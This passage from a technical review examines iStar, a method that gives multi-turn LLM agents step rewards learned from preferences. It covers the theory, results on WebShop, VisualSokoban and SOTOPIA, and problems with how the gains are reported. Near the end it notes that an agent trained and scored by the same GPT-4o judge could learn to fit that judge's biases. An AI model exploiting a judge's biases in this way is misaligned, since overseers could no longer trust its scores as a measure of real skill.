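The previous section's formula for the best policy treated the recruiter's replies as if the agent could choose them. To find the best policy for an agent that chooses only its own steps, work backwards from the end. After the last step, $Q(h_T,a_T)$ is the score $R(\tau)$. Before that, $Q(h_t,a_t)$ is the average of $V(h_{t+1})$ over the partner's possible replies. At each point,

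$$V(h_t) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big[\exp\!\big(Q(h_t,a)/\beta\big)\big], \qquad \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)} = Q(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t)$$

The exponential now applies only to the agent's choices, while the partner's replies enter as a plain average. Adding up the log ratios gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)} = R(\tau) - V(h_1) - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

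The last sum adds up how much better each of the partner's replies turned out than the average reply to that step. It is zero when transitions are deterministic.

Suppose the agent makes either a bold request, which the recruiter accepts half the time, or a modest one, which the recruiter always accepts. A routine goodbye follows. The hidden score is 3 for a bold request that succeeds, 0 for one that fails and 1 for a modest request. The bold request is therefore worth 1.5 on average. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that makes each request half the time, the starting value is 1.28.

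| | Score | Starting value | Luck | Correct sum of log ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold request, accepted | 3 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Bold request, refused | 0 | 1.28 | −1.5 | 0.22 |
| Modest request | 1 | 1.28 | 0 | −0.28 |

The correct step rewards give the bold request the same credit whether or not the recruiter agreed. But training on preferences doesn't produce them. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers the accepted request to the refused one 95% of the time, but the agent said the same thing in both conversations, so the log ratios can only predict a 50% preference.

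In a comparison with a modest request, a bold request wins with probability 0.88 if the recruiter accepted it and 0.27 if not. The average is 0.575, which gives a gap of 0.30 in log odds instead of the correct 0.50. More data won't correct this error, because training averages the probabilities of winning when it should average the scores. When success is less likely, even the ranking can be wrong. If the bold request succeeded only one time in ten and then scored 12, it would be worth 1.2 on average, more than the modest request, but it would win only 34% of comparisons.

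In a longer conversation, luck can also affect the rewards for later steps. Conversations in which the recruiter accepts usually win, so the scoring model can raise the probability of whatever the agent says after an acceptance ("Wonderful, when do I start?") and lower that of whatever it says after a refusal. With full coverage, the requirement that ratios average 1 would prevent this unless those remarks were better than the alternatives. With few conversations, the model can still meet the requirement by lowering the probability of remarks that nobody has compared.

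Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derived the same luck term in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, for agents that solve math problems with a code interpreter. The term is zero in their setting because the history determines what the code returns. They say that the multi-turn DPO loss is valid only in such cases. When a human or another language model supplies the replies, they say, the loss is biased and cannot lead to the best policy. They also show that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck term is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances of the values that follow each reply. So the problem may be small if the partner's replies vary in wording but hardly affect the result.

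They suggest fixing this by training a value network to estimate the luck in each trajectory, then adjusting for it when comparing trajectories. They leave this fix for future work, and it would bring back the critic that implicit step rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

Other analyses of DPO over many steps also assume deterministic transitions. The assumption holds automatically in Rafailov and colleagues' token-by-token analysis, since adding a token to a text is deterministic. Jia and colleagues make it explicitly when they analyse DPO. Liu and colleagues extend the token-level result to whole steps and apply it in SOTOPIA, where another language model replies. Leaving the partner's text out of the loss removes its probability from the ratios, but the text still affects the score. Their equivalence is therefore approximate in SOTOPIA, and its accuracy depends on how much the partner's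 choices affect the judge's verdict.

### Judging results or judging decisions

So far the judge has compared results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge decisions instead. They contrast two models, both of which apply the logistic function to a difference between two segments of behaviour. In the partial-return model, the difference is between the sums of rewards within the segments. In the regret model, it is between the amounts by which the choices fell short of the best available:

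$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big), \qquad P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are segments, $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are values under the best policy.

One of their counterexamples to partial return is a task in which every move has a reward of −1. Two segments of two moves each have the same partial return, −2, even though one contains only the best moves and the other only poor ones. The partial-return model therefore predicts that people will be indifferent between them. In another counterexample, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a second car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Only the second car has received a penalty so far, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial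 return.

Both counterexamples depend on stopping before the end. The two models make identical predictions when two trajectories start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. With a random partner, the models differ even for complete conversations because of the luck term. Knox and colleagues give the example of a winning lottery ticket, which partial return can favour even though buying it was a bad decision. A judge who assesses decisions would treat the accepted and refused bold requests alike and would prefer either to the modest request with probability 0.62. That probability corresponds to a gap of 0.50, so DPO would recover the correct step rewards. Rafailov and colleagues note that an existing method, Contrastive Preference Learning, uses the regret model to extend this kind of training to tasks in general.

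The wording of the judge's instructions may therefore matter as much as the training algorithm. Asking whether the candidate got the salary prompts the judge to rate the result, while asking how well the candidate negotiated prompts a judgment closer to regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. In a grid world they built, the regret model predicted human preferences better and led to better policies. But that task was deterministic, so the human data don't show how people treat luck. The regret model also assumes that the judge can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in a field the judge doesn't know well.

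Some judges may not have a single score in mind. If one negotiation ends with a higher salary and another with a warmer relationship, a judge who cares about both may decline to rank them. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as a legitimate answer that the Bradley-Terry model cannot express, and propose learning several scores instead of one. SOTOPIA's overall score avoids the problem by averaging seven dimensions, which fixes the trade-offs between them in advance.

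### When there are only a few comparisons

The uniqueness result also assumes that every comparison has been made. The four salary negotiations contain 24 steps but yield only three usable pairs under iStar's rule, and three comparisons of total reward can't determine 24 step rewards.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of reward functions that fit the available feedback the feasible set. They say most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from this set and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much loss a wrong choice would cause. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. Their algorithm does this for deciding which of two policies is better, a very different problem from training a language model.

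Which step rewards a neural network learns depends on how it generalises. An update that makes one step more probable also changes the probabilities of similar steps in other conversations. The scoring model could therefore learn from hundreds of tasks that volunteering a weak position tends to hurt. It could equally learn that long or cheerful turns go with winning, and give them credit wherever they occur. Both lessons might fit the preferences, and no theorem in this section implies that the model is more likely to learn the better one.

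### A reference policy that moves

The theory above uses a fixed reference policy, but iStar replaces it at every update with the latest snapshot of the agent. The values behind the step rewards then estimate what would happen if the current agent, rather than the model from before training, finished the conversation. This estimate is more useful for improving the current agent. Liu and colleagues argue that training both models on the agent's latest conversations also keeps the step rewards calibrated to its behaviour. But each update changes the denominator, so a reward of 0.2 early in training doesn't mean the same thing as 0.2 later.

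Xiong and colleagues connect the moving reference with mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits the size of each update but not the total distance travelled. Suppose each round ended at the best policy for its reference. In the deterministic case, the policy after $n$ rounds would be

$$\pi_n(\tau\mid x) \propto \pi_0(\tau\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(nR(\tau)/\beta\big)$$

which is what a single round would give with $\beta/n$ in place of $\beta$. The charge for departing from the original model fades away, and training comes to pursue the score alone. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which a moving reference helps on the tasks used for training and a fixed one helps to preserve abilities elsewhere.

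In iStar, the agent and the scoring model are separate networks that learn in different ways. The agent isn't reset to match the scoring model after each round, so the two can drift apart. Suppose the agent takes a certain good step with probability 0.5 and the scoring model gives it 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the reward is 0.18. If the agent then learns to take the step with probability 0.7 while the scoring model stays at 0.6, the reward becomes −0.15, even though the step is just as good as before.

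Retraining the scoring model to its optimum after every update would make the reward positive again, as long as the step was still better than the alternatives. But a few updates on a fresh batch may not reach that optimum, especially with $\beta$ at 0.05, which puts it very far from the reference.

### Are outcome data weaker than step data?

If someone could give a true reward for every step, would training need much less data? Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it would not. They fit step rewards to recorded totals by least squares and then ask how well the fitted rewards estimate the average total of any policy $\pi$. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

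$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes any action in any state more often than the policy that collected the data. Methods that learn from step rewards depend on coverage in the same way, so having only totals costs at most a factor that grows as a power of $H$.

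This is surprising because errors in step rewards can cancel within a total. The proof relies on trajectories that pass through the same states. Many different beginnings lead to a common state and many different endings follow it, so errors that cancel in one combination of beginning and ending show up in another.

The theorem assumes that a fixed policy collected the data beforehand, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A conversation can meet the last condition only if the state is the whole history, in which case states hardly ever recur. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in the usual token-level setting, state coverage amounts to coverage of entire trajectories.

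What the state records can make a large difference. Suppose a task has six steps with ten options each, the data come from a policy that chooses at random, and a new policy always makes the same choices. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, the new policy takes each of its actions ten times as often as the old one did. If the state is the full history, the factor at the last step is a million, so the theorem still holds but guarantees little.

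The corresponding bound is larger for preferences because, with Bradley-Terry comparisons, it contains the factor $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the range of possible total scores in log odds. This factor is about 55 for a range of 2 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. When one trajectory almost always beats another, we can estimate how much better it is only from the rare comparisons it loses. The guarantees apply to average total scores under a policy, so they can hold even if potential shaping has moved credit from one step to another.

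For agents that collect their own data, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar near-equivalence between step rewards and total rewards, provided that some fixed mix of data could cover the situations that all the candidate policies reach. They extended this result to preferences. They also constructed two-step tasks for which it fails, because the number of attempts needed grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown parameters when the agent sees a reward after each step, but exponentially when it sees only the total.

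Chen and colleagues also found that it can be a mistake to fit a reward model to past totals and then use it to guide exploration. In the worst case, the agent's attempts never produce the data that would correct the model. Their own algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and values jointly. Neither the positive nor the negative result covers iStar's procedure, which alternates between updating its scoring model and updating its agent.

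## Training experiments on tasks whose success can be checked

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on two tasks that have a checker, a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle. iStar doesn't need a checker, but having one makes the tests more informative because a program can measure how often the trained agent succeeds. iStar's scoring model learns only which of two complete attempts was better. If the agent does better than one trained without step rewards, the preferences between whole attempts contained information useful for training single steps. Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on SOTOPIA, but there a judge supplies both the preferences and the final scores.

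These experiments can't show how well iStar works when a judge makes mistakes, because the same program measures success and determines which attempts were better. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains on a judge's opinions and measures success separately with unit tests, but its judge assigns credit directly to steps.

In WebShop, the agent receives an instruction that describes a product. It searches a catalogue of over a million items, opens product pages, selects options such as size and colour, and buys something. A program compares the purchase with the instruction. VisualSokoban is the Sokoban puzzle on a 6 × 6 board, which the agent sees as a picture.

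### One iteration of iStar

On WebShop, each training iteration goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts 16 tasks eight times each, which gives 128 trajectories.
2. The checker sorts each group of eight into successes and failures, and the trainer pairs successes with failures from the same group.
3. The trainer updates the scoring model on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the snapshot of the agent that produced the trajectories as the reference policy.
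4. The trainer calculates the implicit step reward of every step from the scoring model and the snapshot.
5. The trainer standardises the step rewards over all steps of all eight trajectories, which gives each step an advantage $A^S$.
6. It adds this to the trajectory's advantage $A^E$, which it calculates as in GRPO, and updates the agent with the sum.

For step $t$ of trajectory $i$, the sum is

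$$A(a_t^i) = A^E(\tau_i) + \alpha\,A^S(a_t^i)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the step rewards. Liu and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$, which GiGPO also uses for its step advantages, and train for 200 iterations.

Suppose a successful shopping trip has a trajectory advantage of +0.5, but the agent left the right product's page and had to find it again. If the step of leaving the page has an advantage of −1.2, its total is −0.7, and the update makes it less likely. In a failed trip with a trajectory advantage of −0.5, a step with an advantage of +1.2 has a total of +0.7 and becomes more likely. GRPO would have made the first step more likely and the second less likely.

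With $\alpha = 1$, such reversals should be fairly common. If six of eight attempts succeed, each success has a trajectory advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If the step advantages followed a standard normal distribution in both kinds of trajectory, about 28% of the steps in successes would get a negative total, and about 4% of the steps in failures would get a positive total.

In the introduction, the scoring model rates the steps after it is updated, but in the pseudocode it rates them before the update. The order matters because a model's ratings of a batch it has just trained on may partly reflect memorized outcomes.

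It is also unclear how the method treats long steps. The formula adds the log ratios of a step's tokens, but in the preprint, Liu and colleagues describe the token values as "summed and averaged". Averaging would remove the advantage that long steps can get from many small preferences, but the step rewards would no longer add up to the total that the DPO loss trains.

### Groups in which every attempt has the same result

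When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the group provides no pairs, and the trajectory advantages are zero apart from small penalties for invalid actions, so GRPO gets almost no training signal from the group. iStar can still get one, because its scoring model can rate any step, and standardising scales the differences between ratings to the usual size, however small they were.

Such groups are common. When Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, 14 of the 16 groups in the first iteration contained no success. Later in training, the problem is groups that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds 86.5% of the time will succeed on all eight attempts in at least 31% of its groups, and in more if some tasks are harder than others.

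Part of iStar's gain may therefore come from having some signal in these groups rather than from dividing credit better in the mixed ones. A simpler remedy is to resample such groups until the results differ. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried this with up to ten attempts in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*. It raised GiGPO's success on WebShop from 73.8% to 81.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. iStar added only slightly more to a method without step rewards at the same model size (from 71.9% to 80.5%, in one run each). Resampling requires additional attempts, while iStar requires a second model. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison between the two.

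Standardising step scores can give the scoring model's noise as much weight as what the model has learned, especially early on, when it has trained on few pairs. Fan and colleagues also standardise step scores over the group, but never divide by less than 0.1, to avoid inflating differences between near-identical scores. iStar's published formula has no such minimum.

Fan and colleagues found another problem with this kind of standardisation. Their step scores come from a general-purpose model that estimates the probability that a step made progress. On WebShop, the untrained agent often selected the wrong options and bought the wrong products, so selecting and buying scored below the group's average, while searching scored far above it. Training on the resulting advantages made the agent browse more and buy less, although it can succeed only by buying. They fixed this by comparing each step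 with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

In theory, iStar should be less vulnerable, because its step rewards are supposed to be changes in value, and a search has little value if a bad purchase is likely to follow. The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiments also took fewer steps as training went on, rather than browsing endlessly. But this protection depends on how well the scoring model has learned the values.

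### Results

The main version of iStar builds on RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. Liu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and report averages over three random seeds:

| Method | WebShop success (%) | VisualSokoban success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
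| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not run |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| PPO | 78.2 ± 4.5 | not run |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 77.0 ± 3.9 | 81.4 ± 8.8 |
| Before training | 21.5 | 14.1 |

The fairest comparison is with plain RLOO, since iStar adds only the step rewards to it. The gain is 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. If the spreads are standard deviations, each gain is at least five times its standard error. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

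iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is much less certain, at 2.4 points with a standard error of about 2.8. On VisualSokoban, iStar leads GiGPO by 5.8 points, but GiGPO did no better there than GRPO, which is odd because positions should recur on such a small board. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a board of the same size, GRPO succeeded in 67.1% of games and GiGPO in 76.9%. Their own method, GraphGPO, which combines all the attempts in a group into one map of states and credits a step for bringing the agent closer to the goal, reached 87.0%. Liu and colleagues may have used a weak version of GiGPO, or a stronger base model may have left GiGPO less room to improve the results.

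iStar also learned faster on WebShop, where it matched RLOO's score after 105 iterations, in about half the time. Training a second model costs something, but generating the attempts takes most of the computation. Liu and colleagues report that iStar generally did better than the baselines for the same number of GPU hours.

They also point out that the average step reward rose early in training, before the success rate did. They take this as a sign that the agent first learns good local moves and then combines them, but the theory suggests a less interesting explanation. Over the reference policy's own steps, the probability ratios average 1, so their logarithms average zero or less. (For example, ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 have logarithms of −0.69 and 0.41, which average −0.14.) In iStar, the reference policy is the snapshot that generated the steps. So unless the scoring model has already trained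 on those steps, its expected reward can't be positive, and it rises towards zero only as the two models' probabilities converge.

On VisualSokoban, where the early rise was especially clear, the agent is a vision-language model, while the scoring model starts from a text-only model of the same family. A text-only model can't process images of the board, so unless it receives a description in words, it has to rate each move by what the agent writes about it. It may therefore be rewarding good reasoning more than good moves. That could still help the agent, but the step rewards would be a poor guide to which push lost the game.

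### PRIME, the token-level predecessor

PRIME (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) brought implicit rewards into reinforcement learning for single-turn problems. Like iStar, it trains the scoring model alongside the policy. But PRIME's scoring model learns from success labels with cross-entropy instead of from pairs, and it gives every token its own reward. Liu and colleagues left PRIME out of their VisualSokoban experiments because they consider it applicable only to binary outcomes, although whether the agent solved the puzzle is a binary outcome.

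On WebShop, PRIME kept pace with iStar early in training, then stalled and fluctuated sharply. iStar learns from pairs instead of labels and assigns credit to steps instead of tokens, so this comparison alone can't show which change helped. A token-level version of iStar, which still learned from pairs, did about as well as PRIME (82.0% in a single run, against PRIME's average of 81.5%). The switch to steps therefore seems to matter more than the switch to pairs.

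Wang and colleagues provide independent support. They kept the cross-entropy loss but assigned rewards to whole turns instead of tokens. One of their tasks is mathematics tutoring, in which a simulated student reveals a problem bit by bit and another model checks the final answer against the known solution. They report that turn rewards consistently beat PRIME's token rewards under three training algorithms. They also compared against a baseline that splits the outcome reward randomly among the turns. Beating this baseline is stronger evidence that how the reward is divided matters than beating a method with no step rewards, because any extra variation in the updates might help an agent explore.

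### Variations on the method

Liu and colleagues changed one part of iStar at a time, with one training run for each version:

| Version | WebShop success (%) | VisualSokoban success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome rewards only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| With the game's own step rewards | not applicable | 87.5 |
| With step rewards merged into outcome rewards | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| With token rewards | 82.0 | 89.1 |
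| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The game's own rewards give a point for pushing a box onto a target, deduct a point for pushing one off, and deduct a tenth of a point for every move. They give no credit for preparation, so walking round a box to push it from the better side loses several tenths of a point. Pushing a box onto a target earns a point even if it blocks the next box. A reward learned from complete games could give credit for the detour, which may be why the implicit rewards did better.

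In the merged version, the trainer adds the implicit rewards to the outcome rewards before calculating a single advantage. Liu and colleagues conclude from this version's weaker results that final success should "gate" the credit for steps, to stop the agent from exploiting the step rewards. But iStar's own formula adds separate step and outcome advantages, so a step with a high enough reward gets positive credit even in a failed attempt. A more likely benefit of separate advantages is that each is standardised on its own, so neither can make the other negligible.

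The balance between the two advantages made a large difference on WebShop. Plain RLOO corresponds to $\alpha = 0$:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 76.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 78.1 |

At $\alpha = 2$, the step advantages vary twice as much as the trajectory advantages, and most of the gain disappears. This is consistent with the step signal being informative but noisy, so that it helps as a correction to the outcome but does harm when it dominates. Cheng and colleagues removed the trajectory advantage from GiGPO. The success rate fell from 76.9% to 62.5% on Sokoban but hardly changed on WebShop or on the household tasks of ALFWorld.

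The results for $\beta$ follow no clear pattern. Success was 89.1% at $\beta = 0.05$, 82.8% at 0.1 and 85.2% at 0.5. The trainer standardises the step rewards, so multiplying them all by the same number has no effect, and $\beta$ matters only through the training of the scoring model.

Restoring a penalty on the agent for departing from a frozen model reduced success from 89.1% to 82.8%. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent may have to behave very differently from an ordinary language model to succeed. They also say all methods shared the same training settings, so the missing penalty shouldn't explain iStar's lead over the others.

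### How much noise the numbers contain

The success rates from the single training runs are all rounded multiples of 1/128, which suggests that Liu and colleagues tested each agent on 128 tasks. If so, iStar succeeded on 114 WebShop tasks and its token-level version on 105. At a success rate of about 85%, the standard error from 128 tasks is 3.2 percentage points for one agent and about 4.5 for the difference between two. Testing both agents on the same tasks would somewhat reduce the error in the difference, but randomness in training adds to it.

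The iStar run in these comparisons also scored above its average, reaching 89.1% against a three-seed mean of 86.5%. Compared with that mean, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1.2$ look about as good as $\alpha = 1$, and the advantage over token rewards shrinks from 7.1 points to 4.5. The paper's text adds to the uncertainty by giving iStar's gain over RLOO as 6.3% on both tasks, while the gains are 9.1 and 5.4 points in the averages and 12.5 and 7.1 points in the single runs.

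Liu and colleagues also report the best validation result from each run instead of the last one, which inflates every method's figures. For example, if an agent's true success rate stayed at 83% over ten checks of 128 tasks each, and the errors were independent, its best result would average about 88%. The inflation is probably largest for unstable methods, so it doesn't obviously favour iStar. But someone who used the final agent should expect a lower success rate than the one in the table.

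The tasks are short and the models are small. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) ends WebShop episodes after 15 turns, and *AdaStep* (2026) allows 30. A software repair can take more than 100 steps, so there are many more ways to divide credit for the outcome among them. Liu and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Their smaller experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gave a similar ranking (iStar 80.5%, PRIME 74.2%, GiGPO 72.7%, RLOO 71.9%).

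### Results from other laboratories

GRPO and GiGPO provide a way to see how far results on these tasks depend on who runs the experiment. Jung and colleagues used the newer Qwen3.5 models, while the others used Qwen2.5. All figures are success rates in percent:

| Study | Model size | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: GiGPO | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 80.1 | 84.1 | not run | not run |
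| Cheng and colleagues | 7B | 75.0 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 94.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5B | 71.4 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 90.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5B | 59.1 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 86.3 |
| Jung and colleagues | 4B | 45.7 | 40.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Jung and colleagues | 2B | 42.5 | 44.6 | 84.1 | 85.8 |

GiGPO beats GRPO in all but one comparison, which it loses by almost five points. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, its lead over GRPO is larger on ALFWorld, where states recur often, than on WebShop. This is consistent with GiGPO learning from repeated states. WebShop is therefore a fairly easy benchmark on which to outdo GiGPO, and Liu and colleagues didn't test iStar on ALFWorld.

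Results differ more between laboratories than between most methods. Fan and colleagues quote an earlier result of 52.1% for RLOO on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while Liu and colleagues obtained 71.9% with the same algorithm and base model. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups published WebShop results by step limit and training software version because both vary. Laboratories also train for different numbers of iterations (200 for Liu and colleagues, 150 for Fan and colleagues, 100 for Jung and colleagues) and differ in which agent they test. Fan and colleagues test the final agent on 500 shopping tasks.

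iStar's 86.5% therefore can't be set beside a figure from another paper. Only a new run of iStar in the same set-up as its competitors would settle the ranking, and no independent replication or comparison of this kind has come to light. Cheng and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, *Depth Before Breadth*, *AdaStep* and *HISR* (2026) all propose training methods for multi-step agents, and none of them lists iStar among its baselines. Most compare themselves with GiGPO instead. Convenience may be part of the reason, since several of them build on GiGPO's published code or copy its reported results.

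iStar and GraphGPO can be compared indirectly because both were tested against GiGPO. On WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, iStar beat GiGPO by 2.4 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and GraphGPO beat it by 1.9 points in Cheng and colleagues'. Both leads are within the variation between runs, so they don't show whether iStar or GraphGPO is better. Unlike iStar, GraphGPO needs states that recur.

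## Training experiments on conversations scored by a model

In SOTOPIA, which simulates social conversations, a model judge scores the conversations in place of a checker. iStar works much as it does on WebShop, with 16 tasks per iteration and eight conversations per task, but it runs for 800 iterations instead of 200 and builds on GRPO instead of RLOO. The training scenarios come from SOTOPIA-π and don't overlap with the test scenarios. The trajectory advantage comes from the judge's goal scores, but for the scoring model, Liu and colleagues keep only whether each score is above 6, so a 7 and a 10 count the same.

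They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. At test time, each agent talked either to a copy of itself or to GPT-4o. The hard scenarios are a subset that demands more strategic reasoning. The trained agents' scores are averages over three random seeds:

| Base model | Partner | Scenarios | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with iStar | Gain from iStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | itself | hard | 5.56 | 6.97 ± 0.24 | 7.11 ± 0.19 | 0.14 |
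| Qwen | itself | all | 6.77 | 8.31 ± 0.06 | 8.42 ± 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | GPT-4o | hard | 5.51 | 6.42 ± 0.31 | 6.76 ± 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Qwen | GPT-4o | all | 7.30 | 7.84 ± 0.06 | 8.36 ± 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Llama | itself | hard | 5.89 | 7.92 ± 0.08 | 8.06 ± 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Llama | itself | all | 6.95 | 9.12 ± 0.02 | 9.20 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Llama | GPT-4o | hard | 5.82 | 6.68 ± 0.03 | 7.16 ± 0.14 | 0.48 |
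| Llama | GPT-4o | all | 7.43 | 8.14 ± 0.02 | 8.45 ± 0.03 | 0.31 |

iStar does better in all eight rows, though these aren't eight independent tests, because each trained agent contributes to four of them. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gains on hard scenarios in self-chat are only 0.8 and 1.8 times their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. The gains on the full set are at least 2.8 times their standard errors, and those with GPT-4o as partner are mostly much clearer than those in self-chat.

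GRPO isn't always the strongest baseline. With Qwen, GPT-4o as partner and all scenarios, PPO scored 8.07, so iStar's lead is 0.29 over PPO, compared with 0.52 over GRPO. The choice of underlying algorithm mattered far more than the step rewards. In self-chat on the hard scenarios, Qwen trained with RLOO scored 5.70, 1.27 points below GRPO and barely above the untrained model. GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

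### The reported gains of 14% and 48%

Liu and colleagues state that iStar improves goal completion in hard scenarios by 14% in self-chat (from 7.92 to 8.06) and by up to 48% with GPT-4o (from 6.68 to 7.16). These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%. A 48% improvement would have raised the score from 6.68 to 9.89. The introduction and conclusion repeat the percentages without the scores, so someone who reads only those parts would greatly overestimate the gains.

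If the judge gives whole-number scores, a gain of 0.14 is equivalent to one conversation in seven scoring a point higher, and a gain of 0.48 to about one in two.

### How much depends on the partner

Training in general helped much more in self-chat than in conversations with GPT-4o. On the hard scenarios, GRPO raised Llama's score by 2.03 points when it talked to itself, but by only 0.86 when it talked to GPT-4o. In self-chat, both sides have had the same training, so they may have become more accommodating to each other or learned compatible habits. Llama trained with iStar scored higher than GPT-5 in self-chat on the hard scenarios (8.06 against 7.21), but lower when each model talked to GPT-4o (7.16 against 7.70). A self-chat score therefore depends on the pairing as much as on the skill of either agent.

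The additional gain from iStar shows the opposite pattern. For both base models, it is larger with GPT-4o as the partner than in self-chat, so the step rewards seem to have done more than help copies of the same agent cooperate. Liu and colleagues mention a simulated partner during training but don't name the model used, so it isn't clear how unfamiliar GPT-4o was to the trained agents.

The iStar paper compares iStar on SOTOPIA only with methods that use outcome rewards alone, on the grounds that GiGPO and PRIME are inapplicable there. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gain came from the way iStar divides credit. Average scores on the full set are above 9, so many groups probably contain eight nearly identical scores. Part of the gain may again come from having any training signal in such groups.

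### Training the agent on the preferences directly

The DPO loss can also train the agent itself, without step rewards. Liu and colleagues tried this with Llama in self-chat. The agent learned from an existing set of conversations in the offline version and from its own conversations, which the trainer paired by the judge's scores, in the online version. Both versions began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. GRPO and iStar skipped this stage.

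| Method | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.89 | 6.95 |
| DPO, offline | 6.40 | 8.29 |
| DPO, online | 6.68 | 8.46 |
| GRPO | 7.92 | 9.12 |
| GRPO with iStar | 8.06 | 9.20 |

On the hard scenarios, iStar beats online DPO by 1.38 points, but GRPO alone beats it by 1.24. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence for reinforcement learning over DPO and provides little evidence about step rewards. The gap fits Xiong and colleagues' warning that multi-turn DPO is biased when another language model supplies the replies. But it could be explained equally well by the fact that DPO ignores how far apart two scores are, while GRPO uses the scores themselves.

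### Who was the judge?

GPT-4o judged the test conversations, with its sampling temperature set to zero to minimize variation in its scores. Liu and colleagues do not explicitly say which model judged the training conversations. It was very probably also GPT-4o, because they describe SOTOPIA as using GPT-4o to score the agents at the end of each dialogue and they name no other judge. GPT-4o was also the conversation partner in half of the tests.

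If GPT-4o did judge in both phases, an agent that learned to fit its scoring biases during training would also score well at test time because of them. Scores from a different model, or from people, would have helped to separate this effect from real negotiating skill, but the paper includes neither. It also reports results only for goal completion, not for SOTOPIA's other six dimensions, so an agent that got its price by damaging the relationship would look successful. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that the scoring model was trained only on preferences about goal completion.

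### ITPO: dividing a score among turns

Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also derives turn rewards from a scoring model. This model starts as a copy of the agent and is trained with cross-entropy on an outcome score $y$ between 0 and 1 instead of on preferences. The reference policy stays fixed, whereas iStar's follows the agent. The reward for turn $k$ is its implicit step reward $r_k$, the sum of the scaled log ratios of the turn's tokens.

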